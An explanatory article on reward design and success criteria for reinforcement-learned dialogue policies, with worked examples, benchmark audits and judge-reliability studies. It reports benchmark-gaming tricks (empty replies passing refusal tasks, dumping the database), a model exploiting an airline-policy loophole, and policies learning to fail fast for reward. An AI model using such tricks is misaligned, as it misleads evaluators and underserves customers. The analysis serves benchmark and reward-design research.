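# Reward Design, Success Criteria and the Limits of Corpus Training for Reinforcement-Learned Dialogue Policies

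## What is a dialogue policy, and how does reinforcement learning train one?

A dialogue policy is the rule by which a conversational system picks its next move, such as asking a question, looking something up, making a booking or ending the call. In early telephone systems, programmers wrote that rule by hand. Since the late 1990s, researchers have also trained policies by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. The designer then only has to specify which results are good, not the right move for every situation. Specifying them correctly is important because training pushes the policy towards whatever earns reward, whether or not it helps the user.

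Most of the research concerns task-oriented dialogue, in which the user has a specific goal, such as finding a hotel or changing a flight.

### One request through a classic system

A tourist in Cambridge might want a moderately priced restaurant in the centre that serves Australasian food, or British food if there is no such place. The tourist also wants a table for three at 18:30 on Monday and the booking's reference number. Together, these requirements make up the user goal. *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition* (Takanobu, Liang and Huang, 2020) represents a goal as a pair, G = (C, R), where C holds the constraints (centre, moderate, Australasian) and R holds the requests for information, such as an address or a phone number. Only the user knows the goal and only the system can see the database, so each has to learn what the other knows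 through dialogue.

Designers break a task like this into slots, which are attributes such as area, price range or food type. During the conversation, the system has to fill each slot with a value or report its value to the user. Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018), in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, distinguish informable slots, which the user can specify to narrow the search, from requestable slots, which the user can ask about.

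*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, a survey by Gao, Galley and Li (2018), describes the classic system, which is a chain of four modules. Suppose the tourist opens with "I need somewhere to eat in the centre, nothing too expensive." The language understanding module converts the sentence into dialogue acts, which are short codes for what a speaker is doing, in this case inform(area=centre) and inform(pricerange=moderate). The state tracker adds these to its record of the conversation. The policy takes that record as input and selects an act in reply, perhaps request(food). The generation module then puts the act into words: "What kind of food would you like?"

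Dialogue systems often misunderstand users, especially over the telephone, so a good tracker keeps more than one possible interpretation. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) compares learning algorithms in a system whose understanding module gives the tracker a list of candidate interpretations with confidence scores. The tracker turns this list into a belief state, a probability distribution over what the user may have meant. If "centre" has a probability of 0.6 and "south" 0.3, it may be worth using a turn to ask "Did you say the centre?" The system also has hand-written rules, called action masks, that block senseless actions such as booking a hotel before the user has given any dates.

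The tourist's conversation might then run for five turns, where a turn is one user utterance and the system's reply. The system asks about food. The tourist says Australasian, and the system reports that there is no such restaurant. The tourist settles for British, and the system names a restaurant. The tourist accepts and gives the party size and the time, and the system makes the booking. Finally, the tourist asks for the reference number, and the system provides it.

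### One model in place of four

A single large language model can now do all of this. It reads the whole conversation as text and writes the next message. To use the database, it writes a tool call, a structured command that other software executes. *T1-Bench* (2026) tests such assistants by requiring one model to keep track of the conversation while it searches, filters, books, modifies and cancels. A second language model plays the customer.

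Systems like these no longer have separate modules, but they still make the same decisions, and researchers still describe them in the old vocabulary. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) defines the state as the full history of the conversation and the action as the agent's next message. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains models to hold conversations with a counterpart whose aims are hidden, instead treats each token as an action. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, and the reward arrives once the utterance is complete. In both systems the dialogue policy is the language model itself, which can write any text instead of choosing from a short list of dialogue acts.

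### State, action, reward and return

In their 2007 review, *Machine Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Lemon and Pietquin credit Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert with first treating a conversation with a machine as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, in 1997. At turn t the system is in a state s_t, which contains all the information the policy can use. In a classic system this is the belief state, and in a language model it is the message history. The policy π gives the probability of each possible action in that state. The system takes an action a_t and receives a reward r_t, the user responds, and the conversation moves to a new state.

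The return adds up the rewards of one dialogue of T turns:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At 1, a reward counts the same no matter when it comes, and below 1, later rewards count for less. The return varies between dialogues because users differ and speech recognition makes errors, so the aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

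Casanueva and colleagues took 20 points for a successful dialogue, minus 1 for each turn, with a limit of 25 turns. Under that rule the tourist's five turns bring rewards of −1, −1, −1, −1 and +19, the last being 20 for success less the cost of the turn. Without discounting, the return is 20 − 5 = 15. With γ = 0.99, the value in their experiments, it is

$$-1 - 0.99 - 0.9801 - 0.9703 + 0.9606 \times 19 \approx 14.31$$

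If the system had hung up after the fourth turn, the tourist would have had a table but no reference number. If success requires the number, that dialogue fails and returns −4, which is 19 points less than the full dialogue. If success requires only the booking, the shorter dialogue returns 16, one point more than the full dialogue, even though the full one served the tourist better.

A Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on:

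$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\,\right]$$

After the tourist's opening sentence, the system has an area and a price range but no food type. It could offer a restaurant at once or ask about food first. Suppose (the figures are invented) that offering at once succeeds 60% of the time and takes two more turns, while asking first succeeds 90% of the time and takes four. Without the discount, the Q-value is 0.6 × 20 − 2 = 10 for offering and 0.9 × 20 − 4 = 14 for asking. Asking is therefore better, although the immediate reward is −1 for both.

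A learner has to estimate such numbers from experience. Q-learning starts with rough guesses and, after each turn, moves its guess for the action just taken a small step towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Over many dialogues, the 20 points at the end raise the estimates for the early actions that made them possible. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, by running whole dialogues and making the actions that led to high returns more probable. Both methods have to try actions that do not currently look best in order to discover better ones. The neural Q-learner in the benchmark of Casanueva and colleagues chose actions at random 30% of the time at first, and this rate fell to 5% over 4,000 dialogues.

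Language-model agents usually learn by policy-gradient methods. In one current set-up, from *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026), the model attempts the same customer-service task eight times, taking up to 30 steps each time. It is rewarded only for success at the end, with a discount factor of 1. Training then favours the attempts that did better than the rest of their group.

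### Why not copy good conversations?

A simpler method, which researchers do use, is supervised learning: record competent people at work and train a model to reproduce their replies. But this needs a correct answer for every turn, and most turns in a dialogue don't have one. Whether the system should ask the tourist about food or offer a restaurant straight away depends on how many places match, how noisy the line is and how patient the caller is, and a sensible annotator could defend either reply. It is much easier to judge at the end whether the tourist got the table. Reinforcement learning can work from that later judgement alone, which is why Gao and colleagues describe its distinctive problem as having to "learn without a teacher".

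Casanueva and colleagues raise further objections to copying. The people in the recordings may not have behaved optimally, and the recordings may cover too few of the situations that can arise. Copying also ignores how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. Kreyssig and colleagues point out that copying yields typical behaviour, which suits a simulated user, whereas a policy should behave as well as possible.

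Early results were weaker than the theoretical case for reinforcement learning. Across the 18 simulated settings of the 2017 benchmark, the best of four learning algorithms averaged 80.7% success after 4,000 training dialogues, while a hand-written policy averaged 92.1%. In the small Cambridge restaurant domain, the best learner nearly matched the hand-written policy, with 94.4% success against 96.5%. In the larger laptop-shopping domain, the best learner reached only 69.4%, against 89.1% for the hand-written policy. Learning by trial and error is slow when there are many states to visit and the reward comes late.

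Dialogue policies are usually trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning. Takanobu and colleagues first train their policies to imitate recorded conversations, because the range of possible actions is too large to explore from scratch, and then improve them by reinforcement learning. Language-model agents follow the same order, since they are trained on an enormous amount of human text before they receive any reward. Late reward is still a problem for them. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) trains airline customer-service agents and describes the same difficulty. Each conversation has many turns but only one verdict of success or failure, so it is hard to tell which turn deserves the credit.

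### Where the experience comes from

A policy can practise on real people, on simulated users or on stored dialogues.

Training with real people gives the most faithful experience but costs the most. Lemon and Pietquin wrote in 2007 that reinforcement learning often needed tens of thousands of dialogues. Kreyssig and colleagues note that developers must recruit users afresh for every training run, which makes it prohibitively expensive to try different settings of the algorithm. In the 2017 benchmark, every algorithm went through 720,000 dialogues, with 18 settings, ten repetitions of each and 4,000 dialogues per repetition. For comparison, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people just to test one finished agent, with three conversations on each of 165 tasks.

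A user simulator is a program that plays the user. It can hold any number of conversations, each at almost no cost. The main expense is building the simulator, which Takanobu and colleagues consider as hard as building a good dialogue agent. Language models have made this far easier, since a developer can describe a customer in a prompt and have the model play the part. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes training against such simulated customers as established practice for tool-using agents. Much of the expense is now computing. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* reports about 100 hours on four high-end graphics processors for each trained model, on a benchmark with only 178 training tasks. Simulated users also behave differently from people. The agent that Zhou and colleagues tested succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in as many as 77.8%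 with simulated users, who volunteered more information and complained less.

Stored dialogues save effort because a team records them once and anyone can reuse them. The best-known collection, MultiWOZ (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), contains 10,438 written conversations between a tourist and a clerk. They cover restaurants, hotels, attractions, taxis, trains, hospitals and police, with up to five of these domains in one conversation. The team used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the system. One crowd worker followed a written user goal (the Cambridge tourist's goal is adapted from one of these), while another, the wizard, searched the database and replied. The wizards chose their own responses, so the corpus records human decisions as well as human phrasing. *Where is the context?* (2020) contrasts this with a corpus whose workers reworded prescribed responses.

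Those decisions were not always good. Some of the conversations stop before the task is complete, and Budzianowski and colleagues included only fully successful ones in the validation and test sets. Lemon and Pietquin had already warned that the best strategy may not appear in a given dataset. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from recorded experience, has to work within that limit.

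### Two gaps

The reward can differ from what the user wants. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent worked on τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail service tasks whose automatic reward is 1 if the database ends up in the expected state and 0 otherwise. The people who played the customers judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successes, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Some of this disagreement is probably due to mistakes by the customers, who could not see the database and may have been satisfied with a wrong booking. Still, a policy trained on this reward would learn from a signal that often differs from users' own judgments.

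The other gap is between recorded and live conversation. Casanueva and colleagues observe that a corpus cannot show how a new policy's dialogue would have ended, because what the user says next depends on what the system has just said. Suppose that in the recording the wizard offers the tourist a restaurant, and the tourist replies, "Yes, for three people at 18:30." If a new policy asks about parking instead, the recording has no answer, and the tourist's next line still accepts a restaurant that the new policy never offered.

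## What counts as a successful dialogue?

In the Cambridge example, a system that hung up before giving the reference number lost 19 points if success required the number and gained one point if it didn't. Anyone who rewards a policy for success has to decide what success requires. Researchers have done this in several ways, and the same dialogue often succeeds under one criterion and fails under another.

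### One call, three scores

*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment with NJFun, a telephone system that suggested things to do in New Jersey. The system searched its database by type of activity, town and time of day. When it failed to get one of these from the caller, it searched with a wildcard, which matches any value. Callers worked through six written tasks, such as finding a winery near Lambertville to visit in the morning.

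Singh and colleagues scored each search against the task in three ways. Binary completion is 1 if the search uses exactly the three values in the task, and −1 otherwise. Weak completion is the number of correct values if the rest are wildcards, and −1 if any value is wrong. Their ASR measure, named after automatic speech recognition, adds 1 for each correct value and 0.5 for each wildcard.

Suppose the system has understood only "in the morning" and searches for any activity in New Jersey at that time. This search scores −1 on binary completion, 1 on weak completion and 2 on ASR. The same rules give the other scores in this table:

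| The system searches for | Binary completion | Weak completion | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winetasting, Lambertville, morning | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Winetasting, anywhere, morning | −1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Any activity, anywhere, morning | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Winetasting, Morristown, morning | −1 | −1 | 2 |

A score of 1 on binary completion means the caller heard every matching entry and nothing else. But a list that is slightly too long scores as low as a search in the wrong town. Weak completion separates those cases, because the list from a vague search still includes the winery. ASR reflects how much the system understood, so the vague search and the search in Morristown both score 2, although only the vague one can find the right winery.

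All three measures leave out the caller's opinion. Another caller wanted to see the historic sites of Stanhope that morning. The system never recognized the town's name and offered 11 historic sites from all over New Jersey. By the rules above, that search scores −1, 2 and 2.5, but the caller rated the conversation "bad".

### What improved when NJFun learned

The policy had to learn how open a question to ask and whether to confirm what the system had heard. These choices came up in 42 states with two options each, which makes 2^42 possible policies. In the training phase, 54 AT&T employees called the system, which chose between the options at random. Singh and colleagues used the resulting 311 dialogues to estimate how callers respond to each option, and computed the policy with the highest expected binary completion. That policy opens with "How may I help you?", asks narrower questions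 if it has to ask again, and confirms mainly when the speech recogniser has low confidence. Another 21 employees then held 124 dialogues with it.

The table gives average scores. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the policies were equally good.

| Measure | Range | Random choices | Learned policy | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary completion | −1 to 1 | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.059 |
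| Weak completion | −1 to 3 | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| ASR | 0 to 3 | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Caller's overall feedback | −1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| "Easy to find the place" | 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| "Knew what I could say" | 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
| "NJFun understood" | 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| "Would use it regularly" | 1 to 5 | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

Binary completion rose from 52% to 64%. This increase fell just short of the usual 0.05 significance threshold, though the two related measures met it. None of the callers' five ratings changed significantly, and three fell slightly. With only 21 test callers, the study could easily have missed a modest change in opinion. Very good and very bad ratings both became rarer, and Singh and colleagues had no firm explanation for this. The completion gain is also relative to random choices. They could compare the learned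 policy with standard hand-written policies only through the few training dialogues that happened to follow those policies.

Even with a fixed criterion, the success rate depends on whose dialogues are averaged. On the first two tasks, when callers were new to the system, completion fell from 66% to 55%, a drop that could be due to chance. On the last four, when callers had more practice, it rose from 46% to 69% (p < 0.001). Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy is slightly tuned to experienced callers, since each person in the training phase was asked to do six tasks. They add that a system used mainly by novices might need retraining.

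### Exact tests on a user goal

The tasks in MultiWOZ are longer than NJFun's, but each conversation comes with a written user goal, so a program can check the result. Takanobu and colleagues use two measures, one for the information the user requested and one for the bookings. If R is the set of details the user requested and I is the set the system supplied, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|I \cap R|}{|I|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|I \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{inform F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

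The match rate measures whether the booked venues satisfy all the constraints the user gave. A dialogue is successful if and only if inform recall and match rate are both 1.

The Cambridge tourist requested one detail, the reference number. If the system books the right restaurant but ends the call without giving the number, the match rate is 1 but recall is 0, so the dialogue fails. If it books a restaurant in the south of the city and gives the number, recall is 1 but the match rate is 0, so the dialogue also fails. If it books the right restaurant and gives the phone number, address and postcode along with the reference number, precision drops to 1/4 and inform F1 to 0.4, but the dialogue still succeeds. The success test does not penalize unwanted information, clumsy wording or repeated questions, because it checks only whether the right dialogue acts occurred.

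The names of these measures vary, so a high "inform" score can mean different things in different papers. Budzianowski and colleagues, who built MultiWOZ, use "inform rate" for whether the system offered a suitable venue, and "success rate" for whether it also answered every request. Researchers also run these tests on pseudo-dialogues, which causes other problems because the recorded user never heard the new system's replies.

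Such tests are still in use. *Bridging Reasoning and Action* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which uses a language model to infer constraints for a reinforcement-learned policy, reports a strict success rate and a looser completion rate. On Frames, a corpus of travel-planning conversations, the two rates rank two of the comparison systems differently. A policy trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, completed 60.3% of the tasks, against 52.4% for a rival called ACGOS, but ACGOS had a slightly higher success rate, 43.2% against 42.4%. Thirty people also talked to the systems. They judged whether each task was done and separately rated the dialogue's quality from 1 to 5, because a dialogue can reach its goal and still be tedious.

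### Objective and subjective success

A dialogue is an objective success if a program finds that it met the assigned goal, and a subjective success if the user says the system did the job. In *Learning from Real Users*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) trained restaurant systems with paid participants and found that the two measures often conflict.

The main reason is that a paid participant doesn't need a restaurant. By their estimate, participants fail to follow the assigned goal exactly at least 20% of the time. Suppose the instructions are to get the phone number of a cheap restaurant in the north, and the participant forgets to mention the price. The system gives the number of a restaurant in the north. The participant is satisfied, but the program compares the restaurant with the instructions and records a failure. Su and colleagues note that users' ratings are also so noisy that earlier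 systems trained on them learned slowly and ended up with poor policies.

Their group had dealt with this by training only on dialogues where objective and subjective success agreed. They had to collect about 850 dialogues to get 500 of these, so they discarded roughly two in five. The filter also leaves the policy with fewer dialogues in which someone forgot a constraint, changed their mind or misjudged the result, and callers to a real service do all of these things. A real service can't use the filter anyway, because nobody knows the caller's goal. This led Su and colleagues to train a neural network to predict success from the dialogue itself. When they compared the finished systems, they reported only the participants' verdicts, on the grounds that the objective measure could mislead.

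An alternative is to judge the system by what the user asked for. Su and colleagues define success as supplying all the requested information about a venue that meets the user's constraints, and by that standard the forgetful participant's dialogue succeeds. Takanobu and colleagues use both standards in training, giving their system policy one reward for satisfying what the simulated user described and another for meeting the whole goal. Judging by the user's words is fairer to the system, but when the user forgets to mention price, it doesn't penalize the system for failing to ask, even though a good clerk would have asked.

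### Checking the database instead of the conversation

Because a customer-service agent changes records, a program can judge success by inspecting those records after the conversation, as τ-bench does. For some tasks, the benchmark also searches the agent's messages for particular strings. The test takes little effort to run and is repeatable, and an agent can't pass it just by claiming to have made a booking. However, its results depend on the quality of the answer keys, and it doesn't assess most of what happens before the final state.

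Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten benchmarks for agents. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks contain a request that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent passes these tasks if the database is unchanged at the end, so one that returns only empty messages passes them all. That agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 35%. In a further 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the answer is a piece of text from the database, and an agent can pass by printing the whole database. An agent that used both tricks would score 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks.

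The database should remain unchanged when an agent correctly refuses a request, but it also remains unchanged when the agent says nothing. The test therefore gives the same result whether the customer received an explanation or no reply at all. The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, has many tasks of this kind. *Veritas* (2026) counts 24 of the 50 airline tasks in which the reference solution changes nothing in the database.

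Answer keys can also be wrong. A cleaned version of τ-bench, described on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. The page lists faults in the others, including keys with the wrong passenger details, keys that require cancellations the airline's policy forbids, and tasks set on dates that have already passed. An agent that correctly follows the policy fails such a task.

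In other cases it is hard to say whether the answer key or the agent is wrong. In τ²-bench, passengers with basic economy tickets may not change their flights, but they may change cabin, and passengers in other cabins may change flights. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 combined these rules by upgrading the cabin and then changing the flight. The correct answer in the key was a refusal, so the benchmark recorded a failure. The review *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* quotes two descriptions of this behaviour from Anthropic. The company's model card treats it as exploiting a loophole and reports that it stopped once the policy stated its intent more explicitly. The company's blog post describes it as creative problem solving that the benchmark had not anticipated. The customer got the new flight and the agent followed the policy as written. Whether that counts as success depends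 on whether the criterion includes the airline's intention, which the benchmark did not state.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs from four tool-use benchmarks, including the retail part of τ²-bench, and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). Some agents failed because the answer key did not list the valid result they reached, and others passed without completing the task.

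Even a correct answer key covers only the end of the conversation. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues of the airline tasks in τ²-bench, in which 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final database was correct. An agent might, for example, skip a required check on a customer who happened to be entitled to the change.

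The simulated customer's mistakes can also go unnoticed. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept one agent fixed, varied the model that played the customer, and checked whether each customer followed its instructions. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the customer broke them. The most common fault was volunteering information before the agent asked for it. This barely affected the success rate, but in successful conversations it saved the agent about one tool call on average. The final verdict is the same whether the agent found out what it needed or the customer volunteered it, so a policy can earn the full reward without practising the questions it would need to ask real customers.

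### Language models as judges

Outside a benchmark there is usually no answer key, so developers often have a second language model judge the transcript.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh et al., 2025) uses such judges in both training and evaluation. During training, a language model learns to ask clarifying questions, and a judge rewards each question with 1 or 0 for its quality. The model also earns a reward for using the right format, but none for completing the task. For evaluation, the model talks with a simulated user about MultiWOZ goals, and a judge decides whether its final response satisfies everything in the goal. By this measure, success rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average dialogue shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Acikgoz and colleagues repeated each evaluation five times to average out randomness, but repetition can't correct errors the judge makes consistently, and they report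 no comparison of its verdicts with human ones.

Im shows how large such an error can be. The study covers 2,160 simulated conversations on airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, each evaluated by both the benchmark's own test and a judge based on GPT-4.1 mini. The judge was given the transcript but not the answer key. When run twice on the same conversation, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's test on only 56.2% of conversations.

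To find out which was right, two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automatic verdict. Im weighted their labels to represent the full set. The judge wrongly passed 39.9% of conversations and wrongly failed 1.8% when assessing whether the agent had handled the task correctly. The benchmark's test wrongly passed 7.0% and wrongly failed 11.2%. In one example, the judge passed a conversation that ended politely after the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, even though the policy did not allow it.

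The labelled set contained 11 forbidden changes like this one. The next table shows how judges of different strength judged them when given the full transcript, with and without the airline's or shop's policy document. It also includes the write check, a simple rule that passes a conversation if the agent changed the database when the task called for a change, or left it alone when the task did not.

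| Evaluator | Agreement with people on the task | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Write check | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own test | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger reasoning model, was the better judge without the policy document. With the document, it caught every forbidden change but also wrongly failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. The document made it stricter but no more accurate. The write check did as well as the best judge at almost no cost, but it passes a refund of the wrong amount. It missed 25 conversations in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

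These error rates don't carry over directly to *SpeakRL*, where judging was easier because the judge had the user's goal for comparison, but they show why a judge needs checking before anyone trains on its verdicts. A policy rewarded by the GPT-4.1 mini judge would have earned full marks for nearly every forbidden change in the sample. Some judges are also less consistent than this one. On LiveMCPBench, another benchmark scored by a language model, Vaghasiya and colleagues evaluated the same set-up 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%.

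People also have trouble with some of these judgments. Im and a colleague separately judged whether the agent had complied with the policy in each conversation. They agreed on 65% of conversations at first and 74% after meeting to settle what compliance meant, which is still not far above chance agreement when most answers are "yes". None of the automatic evaluators did better on this question than a rule that always answers "compliant".

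## How do the sizes of the success reward and the turn cost change behaviour?

Once a designer has a success criterion, two numbers are still missing: how much a success is worth and how much each turn costs. The common choice, which the earlier examples took from Casanueva and colleagues, is

$$\text{reward} = 20 \times \text{success} - \text{number of turns}$$

where success is 1 or 0. Together the two numbers set an exchange rate between success and brevity, which determines when a policy should ask another question, when it should skip a confirmation and when it should give up.

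### The price of one more question

Let R now stand for the success reward, F for the penalty for failure and c for the turn cost. A policy that succeeds with probability p and takes T turns on average has an expected return, without discounting, of

$$pR - (1-p)F - cT = p(R+F) - F - cT$$

An extra question adds one turn, which costs c. If it raises the chance of success by Δp, it also adds Δp(R + F). The question therefore pays only if

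$$\Delta p > \frac{c}{R+F}$$

The common reward gives 20 points for success (R), deducts nothing for failure (F) and deducts 1 point per turn (c), so a question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. *An Efficient Task-Oriented Dialogue Policy* (Zhao, Niu and colleagues, 2025) ties the reward to the maximum length of a dialogue. With a limit of 30 turns, success earns 60 points, failure loses 30 and each turn loses 1. A question then has to raise the chance of success by only more than 1/90, or about 1.1 percentage points.

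The same rule covers confirmations. Suppose that the system needs the right area to succeed, that nothing else can go wrong, and that asking "Did you say the centre?" always exposes and corrects a mistake. Confirming then raises the chance of success by the probability that the system misheard. The system should therefore confirm whenever it is less than 95% sure under the common reward, or less than 98.9% sure under the reward of 60 and 30.

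A small change in the turn cost can remove several confirmations at once. Suppose the system has filled three slots and is 93% sure of each. If it confirms none of them, all three are right with probability 0.93³, or about 80%. Confirming all three takes three turns and adds 3.9 points of expected success reward. This is worthwhile at a turn cost of 1, when the extra turns subtract 3 points. At a turn cost of 2 they subtract 6, so the best policy confirms nothing, which makes dialogues three turns shorter but means that about one in five fails.

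*Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) describes the problems caused by a success reward that is too large or too small. If it is too large, the learner has little incentive to avoid irritating actions, such as asking the user to repeat something, as long as the dialogue eventually succeeds. If it is too small, the policy offers unsuitable venues before it has found out what the user wants.

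The size of the success reward relative to the turn cost can also decide which of two finished systems looks better. In one setting Casanueva and colleagues tested, with Cambridge restaurants and a 15% rate of misunderstanding, their neural Q-learner earned a higher average reward than the hand-written policy but succeeded less often. The turn counts below follow from their reported success rates and rewards, and the last column applies the other reward to the same dialogues.

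| Policy | Success | Average turns | Return with R = 20, F = 0 | Return with R = 60, F = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Q-learner | 93.4% | 6.8 | 11.9 | 47.3 |
| Hand-written | 96.7% | 8.3 | 11.0 | 48.7 |

The hand-written policy takes about 1.6 more turns and gains 3.3 points of success. This lowers its overall reward if the turn cost is equivalent to 5 points of success, but raises it if the turn cost is equivalent to 1.1 points.

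### When giving up pays

A system that ends the call without success pays F but saves the cost of the remaining turns. If it carries on for another n turns and then succeeds with probability p, it expects p(R + F) − F − cn. Carrying on is therefore worthwhile only if

$$p(R+F) > cn$$

With four turns to go, continuing is worthwhile under the common reward only if the chance of success is above 20%. With R = 60 and F = 30, the threshold is 4.4%. A system that can stop after a discouraging answer should persist slightly longer than these thresholds imply.

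The earlier Cambridge tourist example shows both effects. Offering a restaurant at once succeeded 60% of the time and took two turns, while asking about food first succeeded 90% of the time and took four. With a success reward of 20 and a turn cost of c, the expected reward is 12 − 2c for offering at once, 18 − 4c for asking first, and 0 for ending the call.

| Turn cost | Ask first | Offer at once | End the call | Best choice |
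|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 0 | Ask first |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Offer at once |
| 7 | −10 | −2 | 0 | End the call |

The best choice changes at turn costs of 3 and 6. Above 6, a perfectly trained policy ends the call even though it could have helped the tourist nine times out of ten.

The p in this rule is the policy's current chance of success. Early in training the policy nearly always fails, so ending the dialogue quickly is the easiest way for it to lose fewer points. Zhao, Niu and colleagues report a case that fits this pattern. They trained one of their comparison systems, a Q-learner with an added bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations, on restaurant booking. Between the 50th and the 500th round of training, its average reward rose from −40.9 to −32.9. Its success rate was 0.7% at the 50th round, 2.3% at the 250th and 0.8% at the 500th, while its dialogues shrank from 24.9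 turns to 9.3. The reported averages imply a turn cost of about half a point per counted turn, probably because the count includes both speakers' utterances. At that rate, shorter dialogues would account for nearly all of the eight-point improvement.

At a success rate of 0.8%, the expected gain from trying to succeed is about 0.7 points, which is less than the penalty for one exchange with the user. Giving up was sensible for a system that weak, but the task was feasible, since the best system in the same comparison succeeded 79% of the time. Reward can therefore rise just because a policy is failing faster, which is a good reason to plot success and dialogue length separately.

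### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's expected return by that number, so the best policy stays the best. Adding the same constant to every dialogue's total reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, because every policy gains the same amount. A reward of 10 for success and −10 for failure is therefore equivalent to 20 and 0, if the turn cost is the same.

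These two operations make it possible to compare rewards that look very different. For example, suppose a reward gives 60 for success, −30 for failure and −1 per turn. Adding 30 to every dialogue gives 90, 0 and −1, and dividing by 4.5 gives 20, 0 and −0.22. The result is the same as the common reward, except that the turn cost is less than a quarter as large.

Adding a constant to the reward for every turn changes the best policy, because longer dialogues collect it more often. If a designer adds 1 point per turn to the common reward, the turn cost disappears and the reward no longer favours short dialogues. Adding 2 points turns the cost into a bonus of 1 point per turn, so a dialogue that fails after 25 turns earns 25 points, the same as one that succeeds after five.

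### The discount as a hidden turn cost

These results assume that a point counts the same whenever it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.99, each extra turn before the end makes the success reward worth 1% less. Under the common reward, a success in five turns has a discounted return of 14.31, as calculated earlier, and a success in six turns has 13.17, so the sixth turn lowers the return by 1.14 points instead of 1. If a five-turn dialogue has a 90% chance of success, a sixth turn now has to raise that chance to 95.9% to break even, compared with 95% without the discount.

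The loss from discounting grows with the success reward, since 1% of 60 is more than 1% of 20. Zhao, Niu and colleagues also use a discount factor of 0.99. In the same situation, with R = 60 and F = 30, discounting raises the required gain in success probability from 1.1 percentage points to about 1.7. Enlarging the success reward to make a policy more patient therefore has less effect than the undiscounted formula predicts.

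One justification for discounting is that users may leave. In *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Paek (2006) points out that a discount factor of γ can represent a probability of 1 − γ that the caller hangs up at each turn. With γ = 0.99, about one caller in ten would have hung up after ten turns. A developer with call records could check whether that figure is realistic.

With discounting, one of the equivalences above also no longer holds. A constant given at the end of a dialogue is discounted more the longer the dialogue runs, so a constant leaves behaviour unchanged only if every dialogue receives it at the start. A failure penalty at the end gives the policy a slight incentive to stall, because delay reduces the discounted penalty.

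### Why scale can still affect learning

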